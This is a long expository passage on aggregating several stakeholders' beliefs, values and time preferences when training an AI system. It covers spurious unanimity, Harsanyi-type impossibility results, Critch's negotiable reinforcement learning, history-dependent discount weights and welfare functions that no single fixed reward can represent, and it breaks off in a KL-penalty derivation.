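The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a choice but not on the reasons for it. His paper *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2015, gives the example of a poor country that could have a free bridge to a fast-modernizing neighbor if its people agreed to it. Some of them want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love it and expect the bridge to bring little more than a few conveniences. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do.

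Mongin argues that this agreement does not bind an observer who chooses on the group's behalf. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another. People's preference for an option is not a sufficient reason, since they may be expressing a taste or overlooking a consequence. The observer should not invent reasons either, and so has to rely on people's own, which in expected utility theory are their probabilities and utilities. If those reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for choosing between them. The argument doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea, and Gilboa and his coauthors likewise say only that the men's agreement cannot justify the duel.

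Mongin treats people's right to decide for themselves, whatever their reasons, as a different principle, democratic sovereignty. A town could let Carl and Dan fight because the decision is theirs, without concluding that fighting is better for them. Similarly, it may be legitimate for an AI system to carry out a joint request from two users even when their agreement is poor evidence that the result will be good for both.

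Spurious unanimity can arise even when beliefs are moderate. Suppose Ann prefers outcome A and Bo prefers outcome B. One plan gives A if it rains and B if it stays dry, and a second plan does the reverse. For someone with utility U who gives rain a probability p, the first plan's expected utility is higher by (2p − 1) × (U(A) − U(B)). If Ann thinks rain is more likely than not, both factors are positive for her. If Bo thinks dry weather is more likely, both are negative for him. The product is positive in each case, so both prefer the first plan.

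Even a small difference in beliefs can produce spurious agreement. Suppose Ann gives rain a 30% chance and Bo gives it 20%, so both expect dry weather. Consider the event that it rains, or that it stays dry and a fair die shows one or two. Ann gives this event a probability of about 53% and Bo about 47%. If Ann prefers A and Bo prefers B, both will therefore prefer a plan that gives A if the event happens and B otherwise over the reverse plan. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under personal probabilities, two people who differ at all in their beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways have infinitely many spurious agreements.

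### Why Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ

Without the premise that everyone uses the same probabilities, Harsanyi's other premises usually contradict each other. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler credit Hylland and Zeckhauser with showing in 1979 that a group that forms its beliefs and values by combining those of its members cannot satisfy the Pareto principle unless it has a dictator. The 1979 paper's title includes the condition that the group aggregates beliefs and values separately.

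Mongin's 1995 theorem applies to an observer who ranks actions for a group. The observer and every member maximize expected utility, each with their own probabilities and utilities. The members' beliefs differ, and some technical conditions ensure that their utilities differ enough too. The result depends on the version of the Pareto principle:

- If the observer must only follow the group when every member strictly prefers one action, the observer has to adopt either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities.
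- If the observer must satisfy Harsanyi's stronger version, which also covers indifference, no such observer can exist.

According to Brandl's summary of the theorem in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), the group's preferences must match one member's unless all members share a belief or a utility function.

An example shows where the contradiction comes from. Ann gives rain a 90% chance and Bo gives it 10%. Ann wants a certain novel, which she would enjoy equally in any weather, and Bo doesn't care whether she gets it. Ann is indifferent between getting the novel if it rains and getting it if a roulette wheel lands on an outcome that everyone agrees has a 90% chance. Bo is indifferent too, so the group must be. A group that maximizes expected utility can be indifferent here only if it gives rain a 90% chance.

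If the prize is instead a record that only Bo wants, he is indifferent between receiving it if it rains and having a 10% chance of it from the wheel. By the same reasoning, the group must give rain a 10% chance. The group can avoid the contradiction only by not caring whether Ann gets her novel or not caring whether Bo gets his record, and Harsanyi's version of the Pareto principle rules out both.

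The duel shows the same conflict in Harsanyi's formula. If the group adds up the men's expected utilities, it values the duel at 1.4. But if it adds up their utilities for each possible result, a victory for either Carl or Dan is worth −1, so the duel's expected value is −1 whatever the odds. A group that adds up expected utilities based on different beliefs is therefore not maximizing the expectation of any weighted sum of its members' utilities for outcomes.

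Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, restate the conflict with weaker premises. They require only that the group respect unanimous preferences between uncertain prospects and rank final outcomes the same way whatever has happened. They show that the group and all its members must then assign identical probabilities. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, note that such results also cast doubt on the common practice of using the Pareto principle to evaluate financial markets, where people often trade because their beliefs differ.

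### Repairs and what they give up

One option is to keep the full Pareto principle and let the group be less consistent than its members. The economist Yves Sprumont has developed two rules of this type, which combine people's preferences between prospects directly. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out the drawback that the group's decisions no longer maximize expected utility. Such a group would also still approve the duel.

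Most other repairs weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to actions for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that a group that maximizes expected utility satisfies this restricted principle exactly when its utility function and its probabilities are each a weighted sum of its members'. The principle alone doesn't guarantee positive weights, so excluding dictators requires further conditions. With equal weights, the group gives Carl a 50% chance of winning the duel, expects −0.5 for each man and rejects the fight.

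The group can then overrule people who all agree. The statistician Howard Raiffa described this in 1968 with a panel of experts who all prefer one option, although another is better when their utilities and probabilities are averaged separately. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer. If the weights are positive, the group still follows many unanimous preferences. For example, if Ann and Bo want the same things and both favor a restaurant, the group will favor it too, even if they disagree about the odds of getting a table.

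Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a related test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so a trade between people with different tastes is less suspect than one between people with incompatible beliefs. A unanimous preference passes their test only if some single belief would justify it for everyone. The duel fails because p cannot be both above 2/3 and below 1/3. The test is lenient because nobody has to hold that belief, and it settles fewer cases than a complete ranking would.

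Brandl gives a less violent example, which fits Ann and Bo well. Their assistant can give them the compromise C, worth 0.7 to each, or a plan that leads to A if it rains and to B if it stays dry. If Ann is 90% sure of rain and Bo is 90% sure of dry weather, each expects 0.9 from the plan and prefers it to C. But if they shared any belief that put the chance of rain between 30% and 70%, both would prefer C. (In Brandl's version, the compromise is worth 0.9 to one person and 0.8 to the other.)

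The ex post criterion goes further by having the group form its own probabilities and respect unanimity only about outcomes, once the uncertainty is gone. The group can then maximize expected utility without contradiction, but it may overrule any unanimous choice between uncertain prospects. The criterion also doesn't determine what the group should believe.

Mongin and Pivato look for positions between the ex ante and ex post criteria. They distinguish two sources of uncertainty. People agree on the probabilities for one source, such as a roulette wheel, and may disagree about the other, such as who will win a duel. Their two compromises treat the second source differently:

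| Compromise | Agreements the group respects | Group's beliefs about disputed events | Equal-weight verdict on the duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the ex ante criterion | All | None | Fight, since 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Based on the ex post criterion | Those that depend only on agreed odds | Its own, with no required link to its members' | Don't fight, since the sum is −1 |

The first compromise accepts spurious unanimity. Its ranking of outcomes also depends on what has happened, because it gives more weight to people who thought the actual events were likely. The second avoids spurious unanimity, but the group no longer has to follow people's agreement about any disputed event. Mongin and Pivato prove that neither compromise can satisfy more of the opposite criterion without forcing everyone to have the same beliefs. They prefer the second to earlier proposals that average people's probabilities,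 because averaging has a separate flaw.

### Complementary ignorance

People can agree on both probabilities and values and still be wrong in a way that an observer could detect. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. They illustrate it with a playing card, but their numbers also fit a race between three horses. Comet and Ember each have a 49% chance of winning, and Dusty has a 2% chance. Ann and Bo can place one shared bet, either that Comet or Ember will win or that Dusty will. A correct bet pays each of them 1.

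Before the race, Ann privately learns that Ember cannot win, and Bo privately learns that Comet cannot win. They don't talk to each other.

| Information used | Comet | Dusty | Ember | Expected utility of betting on the favorites | Expected utility of betting on Dusty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ann's news | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Bo's news | 0% | 4% | 96% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
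| Both pieces of news | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Ann and Bo both give the favorites, Ember and Comet, a combined 96% chance of winning, so the restricted Pareto principle requires the group to bet on them. That bet is a mistake if neither Ember nor Comet can win, because Dusty is then certain to win. Averaging Ann's and Bo's probabilities leads to the same mistake, because it gives Dusty only a 4% chance.

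A defender of averaging could say that it should apply only to the beliefs people hold before they receive private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that the distinction between beliefs held before and after receiving information is partly a matter of convention, since whatever people believe now reflects something they learned earlier. In practice, groups nearly always have to combine beliefs that people have already revised.

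In the published version of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) add that an observer who knew Ann's and Bo's probabilities well enough to apply the restricted principle could see that she rules out Ember and he rules out Comet, and so would know enough to pool their information. They argue that choosing the group's beliefs is a question about evidence, while weighing its members' interests is an ethical question, and that one theorem need not settle both. Their own Pareto principle applies only to events on which even people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as whether a late decimal digit of a measurement is odd. This principle still leads to a weighted sum of utilities but places no limits on what the group believes.

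Communication can also help. In an example from Mongin's 1997 paper, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains only a few white ones, and they put each ball back. Each then estimates how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. If both say it is unlikely, an observer should infer that each drew a white ball, so the number is two. Once the two people hear each other's answers, they can infer this too and correctly agree that the number is even. Ann and Bo would likewise back Dusty if they told each other what they knew. A group should therefore try to share its evidence before merging anyone's preferences.

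### Reserving judgment

Someone who finds several probabilities plausible may decline to rank two options. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (December 2025), Kurata and Nakamura ask whether groups should respect this reluctance too. In their model, a person judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability they find plausible. They add a second Pareto principle: if no member judges X at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either.

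Their example has two politicians, called Ann and Bo here. The status quo is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, a reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bo. In the other, it is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bo. Both think any probability from 20% to 80% is plausible for the first state, so the reform's expected utility lies between −50 and 10 for each of them. Since the reform might be better for each of them, neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Under the second principle, the group can't make that judgment either.

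But the average of their utilities from the reform is −20 in both states, so the status quo is better on average whatever the group believes. Ann hesitates because the first state might have an 80% chance, and Bo because it might have only a 20% chance. Their agreement is spurious even though they consider the same probabilities plausible.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that when people's tastes are sufficiently varied, the second principle lets a group give weight to several people's utilities only if those people all hold the same single probability. Otherwise, one person's tastes determine everything. This condition is stricter than in the earlier results, where a shared belief was enough to avoid the problem.

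They repair the principle by limiting it to options whose possible outcomes everyone ranks the same way. The group can then weigh everyone's utilities, but it must keep a wide range of beliefs. Whichever plausible probability is picked from each member, the group must treat at least one weighted average of those probabilities as plausible. Suppose Ann's plausible range runs from 60% to 80% and Bo's from 20% to 30%. The group cannot adopt only 80%, because it must include some probability between 30% and 60%. If both have the range from 20% to 80%, it must include both endpoints. Such a group may often be unable to rank its options, which accurately reflects its uncertainty but is a practical problem for a system that has to act.

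### The duel under both orders of merging

Suppose Carl and Dan share an assistant that must recommend fighting or not fighting. If developers optimize one policy for each man, using his own beliefs and values, both policies recommend the duel, and so does any mixture or product of them. A KL penalty weakens the recommendation, but the policies still agree. For example, if the reference model recommends each option half the time and β is 0.5, each man's policy recommends fighting about 80% of the time, as do their mixture and their product. If the developers instead assumed each man had an even chance of winning and optimized for the average of their utilities, the assistant would recommend fighting about 27% of the time.

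More generally, if every policy gives one response a higher probability than another, so does every mixture and product of those policies. The finished policies don't record the beliefs and values behind them separately, so someone who has only the policies cannot tell genuine from spurious agreement.

Merging rewards first is not enough to avoid the problem, because developers can merge expected rewards that each man calculates from his own beliefs. The table shows how the order of merging and the choice of beliefs interact when there is no KL penalty:

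| Method | Each man's own beliefs | Shared belief that Carl has a 50% chance | Shared belief that Carl has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize for the sum of expected rewards | Fight | Don't fight | Don't fight |
| Even mixture of separately optimized policies | Fight | Don't fight | Fight half the time |

In the first two columns, combining before or after optimization gives the same result. In the third, Carl expects 0.7 from fighting and Dan expects −1.7, so their separate policies disagree, and an even mixture of them leads to the duel half the time. This is an ordinary conflict of interest, and merging the rewards resolves it in favor of not fighting. Shared beliefs remove the spurious agreement under either order, but they don't make the two orders equivalent.

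Developers usually combine shared beliefs with merged rewards by scoring outcomes. They add up how good each result would be for each person and use one set of probabilities for how likely each action is to lead to each result. Someone must choose those probabilities. With equal weights, the choice doesn't matter for the duel, since both results score −1. But if Carl's utility counts three times as much as Dan's, Carl's victory scores 1 and Dan's scores −5, so the assistant should recommend fighting only if Carl's chance of winning is above 5/6. The person who sets the probabilities can then determine the decision, as can the person who sets the weights.

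Averaging people's beliefs does not remove this discretion. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, describes two experts on a disease outbreak. Alice gives a 90% chance to no outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob still thinks it is severe. Averaging their new beliefs equally gives a mild and a severe outbreak a 50% chance each. Averaging their original beliefs equally and then updating gives a severe outbreak a 91% chance. Yang thinks the two procedures should differ here, because Alice's low estimate for any outbreak is evidence that she is a poor predictor. Someone who receives only the experts' latest opinions lacks that evidence.

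A deeper objection is that there may be no final outcomes to score. Mongin and Pivato report this argument from Hild and colleagues and from Risse, who defended the ex ante criterion in 2003. On this argument, what we call an outcome is itself an uncertain prospect when we describe it in more detail. Winning the duel might lead to a long and happy life or to years in prison, and Carl's utility for winning already depends on which he thinks is likelier. Scoring outcomes therefore reduces the influence of conflicting beliefs but doesn't eliminate it. It works best when developers describe outcomes in enough detail to cover the facts people disagree about most.

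### Why ratings of actions don't solve the problem

Suppose developers ask Carl and Dan to rate the two recommendations instead of the possible results. Each man rates fighting at 0.7, his expected utility, and not fighting at 0. The developers add the ratings and train one policy to maximize the total, and the resulting assistant recommends the duel. They merged the ratings before optimization, but each rating already combined a man's values with his beliefs.

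The developers cannot undo this from the ratings alone, even if they know which probability of winning they want to use instead of Carl's. His 0.7 might mean that he gives himself a 90% chance of winning and values losing at −2, a 95% chance and values losing at −5, or a 70% chance and values losing at 0. Replacing his belief with a 50% chance would change the rating to −0.5 in the first case, −2 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

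Comparisons between responses have the same limitation. Suppose a chatbot gives one answer for building Mongin's bridge and one against, and annotators from both groups prefer the answer in favor. When every annotator prefers the same answer, a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the labels best by making the gap between the two scores as large as possible. The labels don't distinguish this spurious agreement from unanimous agreement for good reasons.

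How much this matters depends on the task. With a joke or a poem, most of what annotators care about happens while they read it, so their ratings mostly reflect their values. With medical, financial or political advice, the consequences come later, so annotators have to guess them. The heart transplant study reduced this problem by asking respondents about outcomes and using data to work out which policies would produce them.

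Asking for more ratings of actions may not separate beliefs from values either. In the 2022 version of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante point out that an outcome's value can depend on the circumstances in which it occurs, in which case people's preferences between actions don't clearly reveal their beliefs. For example, a farmer might prefer a bet that pays out in a drought because she expects a drought, or because she would need the money more if one came. Developers would have to ask her separately how likely she thinks a drought is and how much the money would be worth to her with and without one.

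Even direct questions about values can mislead if people don't work out their answers. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) model people for whom learning how much they value a product takes effort. They find that, in this model, even a careful experiment can recover only a restricted set of facts about a population's preferences.

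## When no single fixed reward can represent several stakeholders

Developers who score outcomes with one set of probabilities get a single fixed reward, which always gives the same score to the same action in the same situation. Sometimes no such reward can represent all the stakeholders, whatever weights the developers choose. This can happen when stakeholders want the system to respect their own forecasts, when they differ in patience, or when they want a welfare function that isn't a weighted sum.

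### Different forecasts

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies an agent that acts for two people over many steps and makes observations along the way. The two have different utilities and different beliefs about what the agent will observe. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change their mind. They want a policy that is Pareto optimal when each judges it by their own beliefs.

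Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example with a cake. Suppose Ann and Bo own a robot that will divide it. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake is worth 20, and no cake is worth 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red and Bo is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Ann and a green one to Bo, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan before the robot sees the cake. No fixed weights produce it:

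| Weight on Ann's utility | What the robot does | Ann expects | Bo expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bo the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Ann the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Depends on the color | Gives Ann a red cake and Bo a green one | 27 | 27 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of the options tie. Even if the robot uses the color to break the tie, one person expects at most 20.

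Critch derives how the weights have to change. The agent can choose between policies at random before it starts, so, as with shared beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of expected utilities:

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

Here E₁ is an expectation by the first person's probabilities and E₂ by the second person's. Now suppose the agent has taken actions a and made observations o. Let P₁(o | a) be the probability that the first person gave to those observations, given those actions. What the agent does from this point on affects that person's original expected utility only in proportion to P₁(o | a), and the same goes for the second person. The next action should therefore maximize

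w₁P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁ | o, a, next action] + w₂P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂ | o, a, next action]

This condition is recursive because the expected utilities depend on later actions that must also meet it. The agent can solve it by working backward from the last step.

Suppose Ann and Bo start with weights of 0.5 each, and the agent receives a signal that Ann had given a 90% chance and Bo a 10% chance. Multiplying each person's weight by that chance gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the signal is a red cake, giving it all to Ann now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bo scores 3. After a second signal of the same kind, independent of the first in both people's view, the weights would be about 0.99 and 0.01. If the second signal instead favored Bo equally strongly, the weights would return to 0.5 each.

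A change in the weights does not always change the agent's behavior. If half a cake were worth 28 to each person, the robot would split the cake regardless of its color. When people share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights. The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. Even a policy that serves only Ann can be Pareto optimal, so the two of them still have to bargain over the weights.

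### Why this is not ordinary Bayesian updating

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to the evidence, then rescales. Critch uses this resemblance in the proof. Suppose a coin is tossed before the agent starts, and the agent never sees the result. If it lands heads, the world works as Ann believes and her utility is the right one to pursue. If it lands tails, the world works as Bo believes and Bo's utility is the right one. The agent's observations make it more confident about how the coin landed. A policy is Pareto optimal for Ann and Bo exactly when it is optimal in this imaginary problem for some probability of heads.

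The imaginary coin ties facts to values. A red cake is evidence that Ann is good at predicting colors, but not that her interests matter more. An ordinary Bayesian robot that began with equal confidence in both people's theories would also become 90% confident in Ann's. But it would use that confidence to predict the results for both people, keep weighting their utilities equally, and split the cake. Critch suggests that someone whose priorities shifted with such evidence might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

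In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell tested such an agent on a small grid representing a frozen lake (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*). One person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip in an unintended direction. When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The second person had given this run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the ratio of the weights had shifted about sixfold in the first person's favor.

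In a slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The first person had considered slipping impossible, so their weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

### The objection that the gain comes from a bet

Ann and Bo's agreement about the cake is in effect a bet on its color. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Critch's scheme as one in which people bet with their weights instead of money. Ann and Bo would not make this bet if they agreed about the color. If both gave red a probability of p, Ann would expect 30p from the bet and Bo 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, so at least one of them would expect at most 15 and would rather have half the cake. Their agreement is an example of spurious unanimity because it depends on their different beliefs.

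Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that such a bargain is bad for the group when the agent knows more than the people it serves. A robot that already knew the cake would be red, for example, would know that the agreement left Bo with nothing. Pitis concludes that developers should try to unify people's probabilities.

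Critch shares much of this concern. In an interview with Filan (2020), he said he did not regard the theorem as a recommendation and that it was also a negative result. An agent that runs indefinitely settles a small bet at every step, so people with inaccurate beliefs keep losing influence. He worried that developers might simply adopt the formula, and that people would agree to a plan that looked excellent given their own beliefs but turned out very badly for some of them.

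He replies that people compare a joint plan with what they could get without one. Suppose Ann and Bo each expect 24 if they buy separate robots. Both will reject an agreement to split the cake, which gives them 20 each, and sign the one that gives them 27 each. The stakes are higher for two countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI system, because the alternative may be an arms race. Even an agreement that treats poor forecasters unfairly could be better for everyone than an arms race.

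This is a good reason to let people make such agreements, but it doesn't show that they will benefit as much as they expect. Critch would like people to share information first, and suggests that Ann might give up some of her weight in return for Bo's evidence. People also have to keep the agreement once they see its results. Desai and colleagues used simulations to estimate the losing person's expected reward at each step. On the lake where moves always succeeded, the second person's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned toward goal 1, and then fell sharply. Someone in that position has a reason to stop cooperating, and Critch and Russell accept that such contracts depend on people upholding them after they lose.

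In reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer questioned whether the scheme would work in practice, arguing that people often prefer a fairer deal to a Pareto-optimal one and might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Another saw an advantage in that people who reported false beliefs would lose influence over the agent when their predictions failed. But this deters only lies that the agent's observations can expose. If Ann exaggerates the harm that an action will do after the agent has stopped running, the agent will be more reluctant to take that action, and she will lose no influence for the lie because the agent will never observe whether the harm occurs.

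Merging finished policies does not solve the problem. A robot optimized for Ann alone always gives her the cake, and one optimized for Bo alone always gives it to him. Choosing between the two policies at random with equal odds gives each person an expected value of 15. Developers could raise this to 27 by following Ann's policy for a red cake and Bo's for a green one, but they can't learn either person's forecast from the policies alone. If half a cake is worth 28, splitting it is better still, but switching between the two policies can't produce a split.

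To satisfy both people by their own beliefs, developers need one objective defined over whole policies that calculates each person's expected utility from that person's probabilities. The agent must track the probability each person assigned to everything it has observed. Developers who reject the bet can use the same probabilities for everyone, and then a fixed reward is enough.

### Different patience

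People may agree about what will happen and still disagree about how much the future matters. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ expresses this: a reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.5 and Bo's is 0.9. Their assistant has time for one job a day, which can be a job worth 10 to Ann or one worth 7 to Bo. If today's weights are equal, the possible plans for two days have these values:

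| Plan | Value to Ann | Value to Bo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's job on both days | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Bo's job on both days | 0 | 7 + 6.3 = 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Ann's job, then Bo's | 10 | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| Bo's job, then Ann's | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The best plan is to do Ann's job today and Bo's tomorrow. But if the assistant adds up the rewards again tomorrow, Ann's job will again score higher, 10 to 7, and the assistant will repeat it. Because the assistant faces the same situation on both days, no reward that depends only on the current situation and action can favor the best plan over the others.

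Pitis illustrates a possible consequence with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever has a total value of 3.00. Playing for one day first raises this to 3.20, while playing for two days first gives 3.18. The best plan is therefore to play for one day and then work. But the agent repeats the calculation every morning and again chooses to play today and work from tomorrow. As a result, it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00.

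Pitis proves that the problem is general. The theorem requires the following:

- The group and every stakeholder satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- They are all dynamically consistent, so what they prefer today for tomorrow is what they will prefer when tomorrow comes.
- If every stakeholder is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
- The method works for any stakeholders, including those with different discount factors, and each of them has some influence.

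No ranking that ignores history can meet all these conditions. If Ann is indifferent between two policies but Bo is not, only Bo's preference can affect how the group ranks them, so the group must discount a delay exactly as Bo does. By the same argument with the roles reversed, the group must also discount exactly as Ann does. Both can hold only if Ann and Bo have the same discount factor.

The remedy is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each stakeholder's weight by that stakeholder's discount factor. Tomorrow, Ann's weight is 0.5 and Bo's is 0.9, so her job scores 5, his scores 6.3, and the assistant keeps to the plan. In the example with work and play, after one day of play, starting work scores 2.70 and playing another day before starting scores 2.68, so the agent starts work.

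The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each stakeholder, not its whole history. If developers include these numbers in the description of the current situation, an ordinary reward works again. The calculation resembles Critch's but uses discount factors instead of forecast probabilities. Unlike in Critch's, the more patient person gains weight whatever happens.

The drawback of this consistency is that Bo's weight relative to Ann's grows by a factor of 1.8 each day, and after ten days it is about 357 times hers. On the tenth day, Ann will want her job done as much as she does now, but the assistant will still be following a plan made when she barely cared about that day. Pitis considers this a strong argument against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, since it lets the first generation's preferences decide everything that follows.

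Pitis proposes two compromises. One resets the weights after a fixed number of steps. The other, called historical discounting, moves the weights part of the way back toward their starting values at every step. In a numerical example, the agent's tastes shift over ten steps from playing often to playing once every ten steps. If the agent retains 90% of the accumulated weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays every ten steps. This schedule has a value of 3.105 by the first day's preferences. The value is 3.200 if the first day's plan binds the agent forever and 2.635 if the agent ignores earlier preferences, so a modest departure from consistency lowers the value by only about 3% in this example.

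Developers could also use one discount factor for everyone. Pitis says earlier work on merging rewards assumed equal discounting without justifying it, and he leaves open whether there is an objectively right rate to impose. The choice of rate matters for an agent whose actions have effects over months or years, but not for a chatbot when people care only about its next reply.

Mixing the finished policies is a poor substitute. Ann's policy does her job every day and Bo's does his. To give Ann a value of 10 over the two days, a mixture would have to follow her policy with probability 2/3, and Bo would then expect about 4.4 instead of 6.3. Following her policy today and his tomorrow would give Ann 10 and Bo 6.3. But finding that schedule requires comparing their rewards and discount factors, which amounts to optimizing the history-dependent objective.

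### Welfare functions that are not weighted sums

Even if stakeholders share beliefs and a discount factor, they may want to protect whoever does worst, for fairness reasons like Diamond's. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that, with the environment and discount factor held fixed, a single reward on states and actions can rank all policies the same way as a welfare function of the stakeholders' expected returns only if some weighted sum of their rewards also does.

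The proof relies on the fact that, under any reward, a policy's expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If two policies give every stakeholder the same return, the welfare function ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them the same return too. The single reward's return therefore depends only on the stakeholders' returns. Because all these returns are linear in the frequencies, it must be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns, up to a constant. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group ranks every possible lottery over outcomes, whereas Skalse and Abate need only the lotteries that policies can produce in a given environment.

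We can use the theorem to test the rule that ranks policies by the worst-off stakeholder's return. Suppose the available policies include five with these returns:

| Policy | Ann's return | Bo's return | Smaller return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A weighted sum must give Ann's reward a weight of zero to rank policies 1 and 2 equally, and Bo's reward a weight of zero to rank policies 3 and 4 equally. With both weights at zero, all five policies get the same score, but the rule ranks policy 5 first. So no weighted sum reproduces the rule, and by the theorem, no other single reward does either.

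Skalse and Abate show that, except in trivial cases, a single fixed reward also cannot represent several other goals. One is to maximize the first stakeholder's return and use the others' returns only to break ties. Another is to maximize the number of stakeholders whose returns reach a set minimum. A third is to maximize one stakeholder's return while keeping another's above a threshold.

Developers might settle for a reward that makes the right policy best, even if it ranks the other policies differently. If the best policy always takes the same action in the same situation, they can use a reward that gives 0 to that policy's actions and −1 to all others. But they have to know the best policy before they can write this reward. And if the best policy randomizes, no reward makes it uniquely best, because any policy that uses the same actions in different proportions does equally well. Skalse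 and Abate's example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A KL penalty can make a randomizing policy uniquely best, but developers would still have to know the right probabilities to choose the reward.

The alternative is to optimize the welfare function directly. Skalse and Abate outline a method that does this for smooth functions by repeatedly adjusting the policy's parameters in the direction that raises welfare. Each adjustment is like a step of training on a weighted sum of the stakeholders' rewards, where a stakeholder's weight is the rate at which welfare rises with that stakeholder's return. If welfare is the product of Ann's and Bo's returns, each person's weight is the other's return. When Ann's return is 0.8 and Bo's is 0.2, Bo's reward gets four times the weight of Ann's. The weights change as the policy improves.

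The minimum is not smooth where two returns are equal, so Skalse and Abate suggest an approximation, in which J₁ to Jₖ are the expected returns of k stakeholders:

(J₁e^(−αJ₁) + … + Jₖe^(−αJₖ)) / (e^(−αJ₁) + … + e^(−αJₖ))

This is an average that gives more weight to lower returns, and a larger α brings it closer to the minimum. With α at 5, returns of 1 and 0 score about 0.007, while returns of 0.5 each score 0.5. However, the score can fall when a change helps one person and harms nobody. If Bo's return is 0, raising Ann's from 0.5 to 1 lowers the score from about 0.038 to 0.007. Another smooth approximation, −(1/α) × log(e^(−αJ₁) + … + e^(−αJₖ)), avoids this problem because it rises whenever anyone's return rises.

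Finished policies can be useful here if developers optimize them for the right rewards. In the example of the four holidays, now with lotteries allowed, the best mixture of Ann's favorite, sailing, and Bo's, the museums, gives each of them 5.5. But a 25% chance of sailing and a 75% chance of the coast gives each of them 6.25, the highest minimum of any lottery over the four holidays. A merged reward can identify sailing and the coast, because they tie for first place at the right weights, but the welfare function is still needed to set the odds.

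If stakeholders care about the smaller of the totals they actually receive, rather than the smaller of their expected totals, the assistant also needs a memory. For example, to divide ten requests equally between A and B, it has to track whose turn it is. Developers can include the running totals in its input and give it a single reward at the end, equal to the smaller total.

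## When merging rewards and merging policies give the same result

Training with a KL penalty makes each person's policy give a response more often the more that person likes it. Without the penalty, you can't tell from Ann's and Bo's finished policies how much each of them likes C. Under certain conditions, multiplying two policies trained with the penalty produces exactly the same policy as merging the rewards first.

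### The identity

For a fixed prompt, let ref(y) be the reference model's probability of giving response y, and let r(y) be the reward for it. As in the population that disagreed about caveats, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies ref(y) by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales:

π\*(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) has a short proof. For any policy π, expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ ref) equals

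β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every π. The KL term is zero if π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

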